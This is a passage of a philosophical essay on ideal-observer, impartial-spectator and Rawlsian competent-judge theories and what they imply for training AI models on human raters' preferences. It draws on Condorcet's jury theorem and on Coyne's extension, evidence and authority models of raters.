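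Ben-Moshe uses this desire to answer an objection from Nick Zangwill. If being right consists in being disposed to win the approval of certain judges, Zangwill argues, then people who try to do right are really seeking approval, but people sometimes do what is right simply because it is right. Ben-Moshe replies that they want to be worthy of approval, and that the impartial spectator's standpoint determines what is worthy of it. He admits he hasn't conclusively shown that most people have this desire, though it is a plausible account of the child.

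The impartial spectator is much more like us than Firth's observer is. It needs sympathy, impartiality and enough knowledge for the case at hand. Ben-Moshe regards this flexibility as a strength, because some cases require far more information than others. But the flexibility brings back a difficulty that omniscience avoided, since someone has to decide which facts are enough. Ben-Moshe concedes that a complicated political decision might require more information than an ordinary person can handle.

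A standpoint built from the reactions of people in one society may share that society's blind spots. Smith wrote that manners that would seem very polite in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, and he thought a nation's manners usually suit its situation. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes a societal spectator, who applies a society's own standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts, from a universal one, who considers everybody an action affects. A societal spectator among slaveholders might settle their quarrels fairly and never consider the people they enslaved. The universal spectator rules out slavery but leaves societies free to differ about politeness or thrift. This resembles Carson's intermediate view, and it gives local virtues a standing they can't easily have in Firth's theory.

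According to Ben-Moshe, people can move from the societal standpoint to the universal one by learning more about those their society disregards and sympathising with them. At first, someone imagines how she would feel in their situation. With more knowledge, she can imagine how they feel in it, given who they are. His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton drew on his years in Africa to reject the claim that African women lacked finer feelings, and he expected that any tender mother who thought of her own infant would pity the people on the ships.

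Ben-Moshe doesn't claim that Newton reached the universal standpoint. The case suggests that knowledge and contact can take a long time to have an effect. Newton's conversion to Christianity in 1748 may explain part of the change in him, but he first commanded a slave ship after that, and he wrote the essay forty years after his conversion.

Some people may never make the change. Ben-Moshe accepts that his account presupposes some commitment to impartiality, but he considers it a modest one, because even slaveholders expect impartial judgments when their interests conflict with those of other slaveholders. A slaveholder could agree with this and still deny that enslaved people count. Ben-Moshe answers that limiting the spectator's concern to one group is arbitrary. He is surely right, but the slaveholder will accept this answer only if he already thinks that group membership makes no moral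 difference.

Smith's spectator is a more realistic model for preference training than Firth's observer, because hired raters can at least partly reach its standpoint. A group of raters might come close to the societal standpoint if they had clear instructions, good information and no personal stake. To go further, they would have to learn about people unlike themselves whom an answer could affect, and comparing two responses on a screen gives them little chance to do that.

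## Rawls's competent judges and considered judgments

The judges in John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) are ordinary people, much closer to Smith's spectator than to Firth's observer. The paper was his first and came out of the doctoral dissertation he had finished at Princeton the year before. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he had turned away from analysing the meaning of moral concepts, which was Firth's project, and wanted to describe a general method for making moral decisions.

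Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding, at least in some cases, which of several competing interests should come first. In the dispute over the care home, for example, the mother might want to stay in her own house while the daughter needs to sleep. Rawls thinks the objectivity of ethics depends on whether such a procedure exists, not on whether emotions cause our moral judgments or whether moral codes differ around the world. He considers science objective because we have a reliable method of checking its claims, and he wants a comparable method for moral rules. He leaves aside whether the method would persuade people who are actually quarrelling.

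### Who counts as competent

A competent judge need only be normally intelligent, because Rawls assumes that ordinary people, not only brilliant ones, have moral insight. She should know the facts of the case and what we can reasonably expect the average intelligent person to know about the world and the results of common actions. In the care home case, she should know that this mother twice left the gas on and roughly what happens to carers who never sleep.

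She must also be reasonable. Rawls means that she bases her beliefs on evidence, looks for reasons for and against each course of action, and will reconsider her opinion if someone offers a new argument. She tries to know her own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings and to allow for them. She doesn't give in to her biases on the grounds that they will decide the matter anyway.

The last requirement is sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. Some of this comes from experience, since a person who has nursed a parent knows how much a carer needs sleep. Nobody has experienced every interest, so the judge must imagine what the others mean to the people who have them, even if they would mean little to her. She then considers each interest as carefully as if it were her own and decides as her sense of justice requires.

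The requirements for intelligence and knowledge are therefore modest, but those for character are stricter. Rawls says we already recognise people like this in everyday life. We call them reasonable or impartial, and we want them to decide cases in which our interests are at stake. He admits that his description is too vague to classify everybody, so he relies on the people who clearly fit it.

### What competence may not mean

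Rawls doesn't define a competent judge by the decisions she makes or the principles she accepts, because he wants to argue later that one reason for accepting a principle is that competent judges' decisions fit it. If we had chosen the judges because they followed the principle, their agreement with it would be no reason to accept it. Hume's account of delicacy had the same problem. On Rawls's definition, a person who thinks the daughter did wrong can be just as competent as one who thinks she did right.

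Rawls also excludes race, class and membership of an institution from his definition of a competent judge. People everywhere can have the traits he includes to some degree, and each trait either helps with any inquiry or, like sympathy, helps people decide moral questions fairly. Belonging to a particular race or class has no known connection with finding things out. Rawls considers it a mark of ideology to claim that one group has a monopoly on knowledge of truth and justice.

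These bans keep particular verdicts out of the definition, but it still relies on a moral standard. A clever and well-informed man who cares less about a servant's interests than about a master's isn't a competent judge, because he doesn't give every interest the same care. Rawls is surely right to exclude him, but he does so because the man is unfair, which is a moral reason.

### Seven conditions on a judgment

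Competent people can still judge badly when they are frightened or don't know the facts. Rawls therefore uses only those of their judgments that meet seven conditions, and he calls these considered judgments.

1. The judge must be safe from any foreseeable consequences of her decision, such as punishment, because fear is a known obstacle to justice.
2. She must not stand to gain from the decision in any immediate and personal way. Partiality is another known obstacle, and Rawls doesn't want people weighing the merits of their own interests.
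3. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and preferably an everyday one that isn't especially difficult. Rawls wants people to judge problems that they know and have had a chance to think about.
4. Someone must have inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to give their side. Rawls thinks that people who don't know the relevant facts can reach a just decision only by chance.
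5. The judge must feel certain. Rawls calls this feeling certitude and distinguishes it from certainty, a logical relation between a claim and the evidence for it. He expects to learn more from judgments that people feel to be correct than from judgments that confuse even the people who make them.
6. The judgment must be stable, which means that competent judges at other times and places have, by and large, decided similar cases the same way. If a third of them decided one way, a third decided the opposite way and the rest didn't know, none of their judgments would count. Rawls thinks it unreasonable to trust a judgment when competent people disagree about it.
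7. The judge must not reach her decision by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. Rawls intends to test principles against these judgments, and a principle will naturally fit a decision that somebody reached by using it.

Rawls calls judgments that meet the last condition intuitive, though they can follow a long inquiry, and the judge may even use a common-sense rule, such as keeping promises. But a rater who worked systematically through a developer's ethical guidelines would fail the condition. The requirement that the conflict be real excludes the invented cases that moral philosophers rely on.

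Stability differs from the other conditions because it depends on what other people have decided, so we can't check it by looking only at the judge or how she reached her judgment. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, points out that considered judgments therefore can't, by definition, vary much among competent judges. He calls a judgment that meets all the conditions except stability a "sensible moral judgment". If competent people who have heard the whole family out are still evenly divided about the care home, their judgments are all sensible, and Rawls can't use any of them.

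### From judgments to principles

A considered judgment states only that, given the facts, one interest should come before the others. It doesn't include reasons, much as a rater's choice between two responses records which one she preferred but not why. Rawls looks for the reasons in a set of principles that he calls an explication of the judgments.

Suppose a group of competent judges has settled a hundred everyday disputes by intuition. An explication of their judgments is a set of principles that would lead any competent person to the same hundred decisions if she applied them deliberately, intelligently and consistently.

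An explication doesn't analyze what moral words mean, so it doesn't compete with Firth's analysis. It doesn't explain what caused the judgments either. The judges may have perceived some special moral quality, or had feelings that came entirely from their upbringing. Rawls thinks this makes no difference, provided that someone could have reached the same judgments by using the principles. To show that an explication is unsatisfactory, we have to find a considered judgment that contradicts it or a case it can't decide.

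Competent judges needn't be trained in logic or mathematics, so Rawls requires principles that an average competent person can understand in ordinary language. A complete explication would cover every considered judgment with as few principles as possible, since we would gain nothing by having a separate principle for each case. Rawls didn't know whether a complete explication existed, but he thought people who didn't believe in one were unlikely to make the effort to find it. The developers of Delphi, an AI system trained to give moral verdicts, later invoked Rawls's paper.

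### Four tests for a principle

Rawls gives four tests of whether a principle is reasonable. The first is whether it belongs to a successful explication of considered judgments. These judgments are more likely than any others to show what competent people have concluded in good conditions, and individual quirks tend to cancel out when many people judge many cases. We would have little confidence in principles that happened to fit the judgments of people under severe emotional strain.

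The second test is whether competent judges would come to accept the principle freely after discussing it openly and comparing it with their own considered judgments. The third is whether it helps with difficult new cases and with questions that now divide people, such as the long-running argument about punishment, by giving answers that nearly all competent judges find acceptable after discussion. Rawls compares this third test to how we expect a scientific theory to predict previously unknown facts.

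The fourth test allows principles to override some considered judgments. When the two conflict, we may feel on reflection that the judgments are mistaken. For instance, competent people often blame others for characteristics that they couldn't have changed even if they had wanted to. When told that this breaks the rule against condemning people for such things, they often decide that they were wrong and accept the rule. Rawls prefers that we can explain the mistake, perhaps by a false belief or a narrow bias, but he doesn't require it.

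Rawls expected few principles to pass all four tests completely. He thought that ethics, like other subjects, would have to advance piece by piece, through explications of limited areas.

Rawls modelled the procedure on inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. We begin with everyday judgments about what is credible, look for principles that would yield those judgments, and then use the principles to settle doubtful cases and correct mistakes. For example, a gambler who has seen a coin land heads five times in a row may feel sure that tails is due. Once he understands the principle that each toss is independent, he will probably give up that belief.

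Rawls uses this comparison to answer people who say that a decision could pass through his whole procedure and still be unjustified. He suspects that they want to deduce the decision from a truth that reason can establish without evidence, which he thinks is impossible. He says that ethics needs only the kind of justification that science has.

But the comparison helps ethics less than Rawls suggests. The gambler can bet on tails after every run of five heads and see that he wins only about half the time. Competent judges who had all approved of an unjust practice would get no comparable evidence of their mistake. In Rawls's tests, the nearest equivalent of a successful prediction is a decision that competent judges find acceptable, so the judges' opinions are also the evidence that their opinions are right.

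### The Inquisition

Rawls proposes seven principles of justice for settling conflicts between people's claims. Under one of them, claims to a share of food depend on need and not, for example, on the number of letters in a person's last name. Under another, people with equal claims to something indivisible might draw cards for it.

Rawls applies to the Inquisition the principle that we may not deny one claim for the sake of another unless we can reasonably expect that satisfying the first would directly and substantially interfere with the second. This expectation must rest on evidence that meets the standards of inductive logic. The Inquisition argued that heretics' teaching increased the number of the damned and so harmed other people's interest in salvation. Rawls replies, without denying that salvation is important, that there is no evidence of the required kind that heretical teaching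 has this effect, and so the Inquisition was unjust.

Rawls's principles also protect people from institutions that would punish them for believing things without good evidence. He presumes in favour of every claim unless it interferes with someone else's, and an unproven belief needn't interfere with anyone. Scientists work on hypotheses they can't yet prove, and religious people often say that proof would leave no room for faith. Rawls concludes that people may believe what they see fit, but need evidence beyond reasonable doubt before acting on a belief in ways that affect other people's interests.

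An inquisitor could object that revelation is better evidence than anything inductive logic allows. This may disqualify him as a judge, because Rawls defines a reasonable person partly by their willingness to use inductive logic. Rawls keeps to his ban on circularity, since he doesn't choose judges by their verdicts on heresy, but his definition of a competent judge still settles much of the dispute in advance.

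Alican argues that Rawls's procedure keeps supporting liberal conclusions, although an objective procedure should be consistent with a wider range of views. He also argues that, because of its safeguards against relativism, such as stability, the procedure mostly justifies what people already accept. The Inquisition example supports this second point, because Rawls deliberately looked for a case that moralists and jurists had already settled. Rawls offered it only as an illustration, and he did require good principles to help with unsettled questions, but he didn't show them doing this in the 1951 paper.

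### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls returned to the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a book about the principles that should govern a society's main institutions. In it, he imagines people choosing these principles without knowing their own wealth, talents or plans in life. He calls this imagined situation the original position. To justify its conditions, he argues that they are reasonable in themselves and checks the resulting principles against our considered judgments. We are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, for example, so the principles have to condemn them. We are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, and we may want the principles to guide us.

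When the principles conflict with our judgments, we can redescribe the imaginary choice so that it yields different principles, or we can revise the judgments, since even the firmest are only "provisional fixed points". By going back and forth, we may eventually make our principles and judgments agree. Rawls calls this state reflective equilibrium, and a new case or argument can upset it. In 1951 Rawls introduced revising judgments as the last of four tests, and by 1971 he had made it central to his method.

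Rawls now drops the seven conditions and the separate class of competent judges. He describes considered judgments as those we make when we have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. He excludes judgments we make hesitantly or when we are frightened, upset or likely to gain. He no longer requires agreement among judges from different times and places. He assumes that people in reflective equilibrium would hold roughly the same principles or divide along a few familiar lines, but for the purposes of the book "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count."

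This makes the later method less useful to anyone who wants to rely on a panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes several attempts to bring other people's judgments back into the method. In 2017 Baderin proposed using the public's judgments about particular cases but not its theories. She doubts that philosophers' own judgments are independent of the principles they are testing, and Rawls excluded judgments based on principles for a similar reason. But under her proposal a philosopher still does the reflecting and may reject what the public thinks.

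Rawls also distinguishes between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium, though he named them only later. A person reaches a narrow equilibrium by considering principles that already match most of her judgments and resolving the inconsistencies. To reach a wide one, she would have to consider every plausible conception of justice and all the philosophical arguments for each, and she might change her mind radically. Rawls thinks moral philosophy should aim for the wide kind. Since nobody can examine every conception, he compares his own with the main ones in the philosophical tradition.

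### Does the method only tidy up opinion?

The philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer both objected to how much weight Rawls gives existing moral opinions. If we test principles by their fit with what we already believe, we may only make those beliefs, including our prejudices, more consistent. According to O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (1976), Hare accused Rawls of intuitionism and subjectivism, and Singer accused him of subjectivism and relativism. Richard Brandt, who had raised the Hopi example against Firth, later argued that confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible. A group of slaveholders could all feel certain of their views and state them as consistent principles.

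Singer returned to the subject in 2005 with two imaginary cases. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks the difference comes from emotions that evolved when people could kill only at close quarters, and he doesn't think it matters morally how long a way of killing has existed. Rawls's 1951 conditions would have excluded both cases because they are hypothetical, though emotions of this kind presumably affect our judgments of real cases too.

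O'Neil defends Rawls by pointing out that he relies on judgments that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such. O'Neil argues that some appeal to moral consensus is unavoidable and that objectivity requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. If competent judges in different societies had nothing in common, more than one set of principles might be valid, but O'Neil thinks this is unlikely and would be a form of relativism we could accept. This defence is reasonable for the 1951 procedure but much weaker for *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls no longer asks for a consensus. Even for the 1951 procedure, the defence depends on competent judges not sharing a prejudice.

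Another defence compares justifying moral principles with justifying induction. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, notes that Rawls refers his readers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who thought we should stop looking for a guarantee of induction that we can never have. Goodman saw no sharp line between justifying induction and describing how people ordinarily practise it. Mikhail concludes that the same principles could both describe our sense of justice and be justified. He adds that Rawls also requires that rational people would choose the principles, a test with no clear parallel in induction. The comparison answers critics who thought that description and justification must be separate, but it doesn't show that any particular set of considered judgments deserves our trust.

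The most common reply is that Hare and Singer's objection applies to narrow equilibrium but not to wide equilibrium. If Singer is right about the footbridge, we can accept his argument and revise or discard the judgment. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* makes this kind of defence. It holds that considered judgments are credible enough to start from, and that background theories and other people's beliefs then clear them of bias. This may be too hopeful. A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders answer that people who know about such effects can try to allow for them.

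Singer replied that a method with room for every criticism is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this description but denies that the method is empty. He says it rules out the idea that we can pick out a class of judgments in advance and treat them as justified on some other basis. If Scanlon is right, a developer can't settle a moral question just by pointing out that its raters were competent and worked in good conditions, because their choices would still have to stand up to argument.

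## Whether good judges define what is right or give evidence of it

A developer could accept Scanlon's demand that raters' choices stand up to argument and still wonder what those choices add to the argument. That depends on how good judges are related to what is right. Perhaps an act is right because good judges would approve of it. Or perhaps they approve of it because it is right and they are good at noticing. (In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks much the same thing about piety and the gods.)

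On the definitional reading of an ideal-judge theory, the approval of ideal judges is what makes something right, so those judges can't be mistaken. On the evidential reading, what is right doesn't depend on anyone's approval, and good judges can be wrong about it, though less often than other people.

### The argument for training on ratings

C stands for the conditions a theory places on its judges, such as Hume's five marks or Rawls's knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy. On the definitional reading, the case for preference training is as follows.

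1. One answer is morally better than another if, and because, judges who meet C would prefer it.
2. The raters meet C well enough.
3. Training passes the raters' preferences on to the model.
4. So the model gives the morally better answer.

The evidential reading changes everything except the premise about training.

1. Some answers are morally better than others whatever anyone thinks of them, and judges who meet C usually prefer the better ones.
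2. The raters meet C well enough to be right more often than not.
3. Training passes the raters' preferences on to the model.
4. So the model usually gives the morally better answer.

Even the shared premise means something different in each version. When 73% of raters favour honesty about the wedding dress, a low setting of $\beta$ can produce a model that favours it 98% of the time. If the raters' choices are evidence, this may be sensible, because people often act on what most witnesses report. But if the raters are ideal observers of Firth's kind, whose reactions settle the matter, their disagreement means that neither answer is right on his analysis, and the model strongly favours an answer they never agreed on.

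### Firth, Hume and Rawls

Firth's theory uses ideal observers to define what is right. Kawall explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that, on this view, acts are right because of the observers' attitudes, so the observers aren't just good at spotting acts that were right already. Ben-Moshe takes the same view of Smith's impartial spectator, though he grants that he hasn't ruled out moral facts that exist independently of any spectator.

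Hume is harder to place. He makes the joint verdict of true judges the standard of taste, which seems to make their verdict define beauty. But in his story of Sancho's kinsmen, the tasters detect traces of a key and leather thong that were already in the cask. Hume may have meant both. A critic with delicate taste detects qualities that really are in the poem, but they count as beauties only because they naturally please human beings in good condition. On this interpretation, a whole generation of critics could be wrong about a poem, because human nature determines what is beautiful. Hume's remarks on Homer's heroes favor the view that judges give evidence, since the moral standard there comes before the critics' verdict.

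Rawls's wording in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* mostly treats the judgments of competent judges as evidence, which suggests that there are principles to discover. He chooses the traits of competent judges for their connection with "coming to know", and he picks out the judgments that are "most likely to be correct". He calls an explication of those judgments a "heuristic device" for finding reasonable principles, and presumes that if such principles exist, a satisfactory explication will come close to them.

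Yet Rawls doesn't mind if the judges' verdicts come entirely from their upbringing, and in that case it is unclear what the verdicts would be evidence of. The best answer is probably that they are evidence of which principles would survive his tests. But those tests rely largely on what competent judges accept after discussion, so the judges would help determine what they are giving evidence about. The ambiguity arises because Rawls wanted to avoid the question of what moral facts are.

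### When a rater falls short

Suppose the daughter from the care home dispute asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to move her mother, and a rater comparing two answers skims her question and misses the line about the gas.

On the definitional reading, her choice has no weight at all, even if she picked the same answer as qualified judges. Ben-Moshe says that if people don't meet the conditions, their responses "are not authoritative in setting this standard".

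This is a serious problem for preference training, because no rater is omniscient. If Firth is right, "well enough" in the second premise also loses its meaning, because a being who knows nearly everything isn't an ideal observer, and its approval doesn't make an act nearly right. Smith's spectator is easier to imitate, so some raters might qualify on some questions, but their choices on other questions would still have no bearing on what is right.

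If, as Kawall claims, people can usually predict an ideal observer's reactions, a developer could hold that ideal judges define what is right and treat human ratings as evidence of what those judges would say. Anyone who accepts the definitional reading and wants to use real people has to make a similar argument and then, like an evidential theorist, show that the raters are reliable.

The evidential reading treats the careless rater more gently, because her choice loses weight by degrees. If we knew how often each rater was right, and their mistakes were unconnected, there would be an exact way to combine their choices. A rater who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

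$$w = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be the right one, assuming we had no earlier reason to favour either. A rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.41. If skimming lowers her accuracy to 55%, her weight falls to 0.20, about half as much. At 50% it is zero, since she might as well toss a coin. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, which is more than five of the 60% raters have together. Below 50% the weight is negative, and we would do better to believe the opposite of what the rater tells us.

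### Condorcet's jury theorem

The evidential reading can make good use of mediocre judges if there are enough of them. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the reason in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, $n$, each choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each is right with the same probability $p$, and one person's mistakes have no connection with another's. The probability that the majority is right is

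$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The sum adds the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right. As the group grows, $P_n$ rises toward 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls toward 0 if $p$ is below it.

| Chance that each rater is right | One rater | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 45% | 37% | 16% |

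With 101 raters who are each right 60% of the time, we expect about 61 correct choices. The majority is wrong only if that number falls to 50 or below, which rarely happens by chance. With 11 raters we expect between six and seven correct choices, so a little bad luck is enough to make the majority wrong. If each rater is right only 45% of the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a developer who hired 101 of them to be safe would do much worse than by asking one.

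OpenAI had a single rater judge most of its InstructGPT comparisons, so there was no majority vote on them. But a reward model fits one set of scores to many raters' choices on similar questions, which works somewhat like a vote across many prompts. This can average out one rater's odd choices, but it can also amplify a mistake that most raters make.

The requirement that mistakes be unconnected matters as much as the 60%. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four out of five prompts. On the fifth, the worse answer is longer and warmer, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is still 60%, and a majority of 11 is right about 74% of the time, almost the same as in the table. But a majority of 101 is right about 80% of the time rather than 98%, and a thousand raters would do no better, because nearly all the remaining errors are on the prompts that mislead most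 raters. Tired raters may well share errors like this. Coyne thinks Condorcet's reasoning may justify a simple majority verdict on questions of objective fact, but also notes reasons to doubt that more raters always mean stronger evidence.

### Moral questions have no answer key

These calculations assume that a rater is right 60% of the time. If the question is the correct dose of a medicine, a developer can estimate her accuracy by giving her questions with known answers. The wedding dress question has no known answers to test her on. The developer can write gold labels, but these are the developer's own verdicts. If a rater matches 60% of them, she agrees with the developer 60% of the time, and how often she is right depends on how often the developer is right.

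We can't work out how often raters are right from how often they agree. If two raters are each right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which is what we would expect if each were right either 84% or 16% of the time, since swapping $p$ and $1-p$ doesn't change the result. We can easily dismiss the lower figure for checkable questions, but for moral ones we need some other reason to dismiss it. If the raters share errors, we can infer even less from their agreement.

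An evidential theorist could test raters on moral questions that nobody seriously disputes, such as whether a chatbot should help someone poison a neighbour's dog. This would catch a few careless or malicious raters. But almost everyone gives the same answer to these easy questions, so a good score on them doesn't show that a rater does better than chance on hard ones.

Another possibility is to infer accuracy from character, as Rawls does when he picks traits that help with inquiry in general. He is more cautious about the capacity to imagine other people's interests. He says that intellectual virtues "are found to" help every type of inquiry, but that sympathetic habits "are believed to be necessary" for fair decisions. He adds that these conditions describe where moral insight is most likely to show itself, "assuming it exists", and don't define it.

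Rawls's caution is reasonable, and his argument does suggest that a rater who read the line about the gas is probably a better judge of the care home than she would have been without it. But Condorcet's theorem favours larger groups only when raters are right more than half the time, so an improvement from 40% to 45% isn't enough. Even decent, informed people could do worse than a coin toss on a moral question. English slave-ship captains in 1750 knew their trade well, but a vote among them on whether it was wrong would presumably have gone badly, and a larger vote would have gone worse. A developer most needs an answer key in cases like this, where a whole group has a stake or a blind spot.

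### Why idealize at all?

An evidential theorist can at least explain conditions C by saying that they make judges more likely to be right. The philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what a definitional theorist could say instead. Sobel quotes his main example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). If we want to know the time from a watch, it makes sense to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a well-kept watch tracks it better. But if whatever the watch read became the correct time, a watch with a dying battery would be just as right as any other, and we would lose this reason to look after it.

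Likewise, if raters' approval makes an answer right, it is odd to insist on raters who are well informed and have nothing to gain, rather than asking whoever is available. The natural reason for excluding a bribed rater is that her choices no longer track the better answer, but a theorist who defines the right answer by raters' approval can't give that reason. Enoch objects more generally that idealizing the judges looks ad hoc, as though the theorist had changed them until they gave the verdicts he already wanted.

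Enoch is willing to grant for the sake of argument that idealized judges give more plausible verdicts than ordinary people do. But he says that many different theories could produce the same verdicts, so we need some other reason to prefer the theory that appeals to idealized judges.

A better reply appeals to how people ordinarily justify their judgments. If we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to picture it more fully, and we trust our reaction more once we have. Idealizing the judges seems to take this practice as far as it can go. Enoch answers that the practice makes sense because people assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value that a fuller picture helps them see. According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't damage a theorist who admits to revising the ordinary notion of value. Sobel points out that many defenders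 of idealized accounts have meant them as such revisions. A developer who took this revisionary view would have to say that its model's answer is better in a somewhat different sense from the one its users probably have in mind.

Sobel's own explanation is that we give authority to informed desires because they are desires for the options as they really are. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure that she is equally hungry each time and that the taste of toothpaste isn't spoiling the first one. These idealizing conditions give her an accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like. Nobody thinks they help her to track a fact about which flavour is best that is independent of her liking.

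This answers the watch example, since it gives a reason to idealize that doesn't depend on an independent truth. But it justifies only some of C. Accurate understanding is a reason to want raters who have read both responses carefully and know how a frightened user might take them. It doesn't justify requiring that raters have no personal stake, since the brother who hoped to inherit the house may know exactly what life in the care home is like. Sobel is also writing about what is good for a particular person, and it is natural to give her own desires authority on that question. A rater judging what a stranger owes his sister has no comparable authority over either of them. Enoch renewed his challenge in a reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

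Ben-Moshe also tries to justify the conditions about personal stakes, by appealing to how people come to want a better judge than the biased or ill-informed ones around them. Moral assessment began with approval and disapproval, so he thinks it is fair to assume that being right consists in the improved spectator's approval. Only that assumption favours the definitional reading. The rest of the account would suit an evidential theorist equally well, because people would also want better judges if there were independent facts for the judges to get right. Ben-Moshe says his account needs to explain why no individual or society sets the moral standard simply by approving, and how everyone might be wrong at once. It does explain both, but so does the evidential reading, which also easily explains what the conditions are for.

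### What raters contribute

A developer that removes careless raters because their choices are unreliable is already treating ratings as evidence. Coyne argues that providing evidence is only one of three roles raters can play, and that developers often move between these roles without noticing.

On the model Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, trying to answer as the designers would if they had time to read every comparison. A designer who thinks a rater chose badly has no reason to defer to the rater. Coyne puts InstructGPT here. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time were less likely to get the work. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes the ethics of all current AI systems as "merely an extension" of the ethics of their designers and sometimes their users.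 This is too sweeping as an account of who does the judging. Coyne reports that in Anthropic's early work on preference training, raters could mostly interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Lu could fairly reply that Anthropic's researchers had decided to let them.

Extension needs no ideal-judge theory of raters, because a good rater on this model is a good mimic. A developer might claim that its designers are the competent judges, but then it would have to defend their character and impartiality.

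On the evidence model, raters give designers new information, so ignoring them would be irrational. Coyne separates evidence about an independent fact, such as whether a dose is safe, from evidence about what a community believes, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Finding out whether a dose is safe requires pharmacists, while finding out what a community believes requires something like an opinion poll. Removing prejudiced raters from the poll would spoil the estimate, since the community contains prejudiced people. A developer that treats raters as evidence of what is morally better needs an ideal-judge theory to decide whose choices to believe. Kawall's proposal shows that this is so even if ideal judges define the standard, since the raters are then evidence of what those judges would say.

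Coyne's third model is authority. Raters with authority give designers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything. An arbitrator can similarly settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. For Coyne, raters have this authority because they represent the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by them.

The authority model differs from the definitional reading, although in both the verdict settles the matter. A legislature settles what people are to do, and everyone can still agree that it has passed a bad law, whereas Firth's observer settles what is right, so it makes no sense to say that it has approved of the wrong thing. The authority model therefore needs no ideal-judge theory. It can still be combined with one, and Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison between political representatives and juries. We have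 reason to accept a jury's verdict both because its members are chosen at random and because juries tend to get things right. Coyne thinks extension and authority can't be combined, since choosing raters for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that would give them authority.

Coyne thinks the choice of model for a given question depends mainly on what kind of standard the question has, which he calls "effectively a metaethical question". He rules out the evidence model where reasonable people persistently disagree and neither an independent fact nor a community's values settle the matter. Raters may help us find the truth about whether to spare a sister's feelings, if there is one. If there isn't, the developer has to choose between its own view and a decision by the public, and the evidential argument for training on ratings doesn't apply. If Carson is right that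 only some moral questions have correct answers, the argument covers only some of an AI's behaviour.

Raters usually don't know which of these roles they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, her own convictions or the standards of her community, and he suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters agree so little. The confusion also undermines the appeal to Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that everyone is voting on the same question.

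## What raters know and what an ideal judge would know

Raters can give evidence about which of two answers is better only if they know enough about the case, and Firth, Rawls and Hume disagree about how much is enough. Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact. Rawls's competent judge needs only average general knowledge and the facts of the case. Hume's true judge needs long practice with the kind of work she is judging, such as epics, but not complete knowledge of its background.

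### A question about painkillers

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he takes ibuprofen for a bad knee and that his doctor has just prescribed lisinopril for his blood pressure. He is sure it's fine to take both and asks the chatbot to confirm it. Response A confirms it and adds that millions of people take ibuprofen without trouble. Response B correctly warns that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys, particularly in older people, and suggests that he talk to a pharmacist before his next dose.

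A rater sees the man's message, the two responses and her instructions, but she doesn't know his age, the condition of his kidneys, or whether he takes ibuprofen every day or twice a year. Unless she knows about these drugs, she can't tell B's warning from the cautions that chatbots add to almost everything. She also won't find out what he did next. He may have gone to the pharmacist, stopped the wrong tablet in a panic, or ignored the answer and come to no harm.

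Firth's observer knows all of this, but its knowledge would be less useful for training than it seems. Suppose the man takes ibuprofen twice a year and his kidneys are excellent. An observer who knew that might well approve of reassuring him. But the model has no information about his kidneys, and it will apply what it learns from this comparison to everyone who sends a similar message, including an eighty-year-old woman who takes ibuprofen every morning. A rater who judged with knowledge the model lacks could train it to be reckless. It would be more useful for her to know what sort of people ask this question, how often A would harm them and how badly. Firth could reply that his observer knows this too, and would disapprove of reassuring someone without knowing the state of their kidneys, even when it turns out well. That seems right, but then the observer's knowledge of this man's kidneys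 doesn't affect its verdict.

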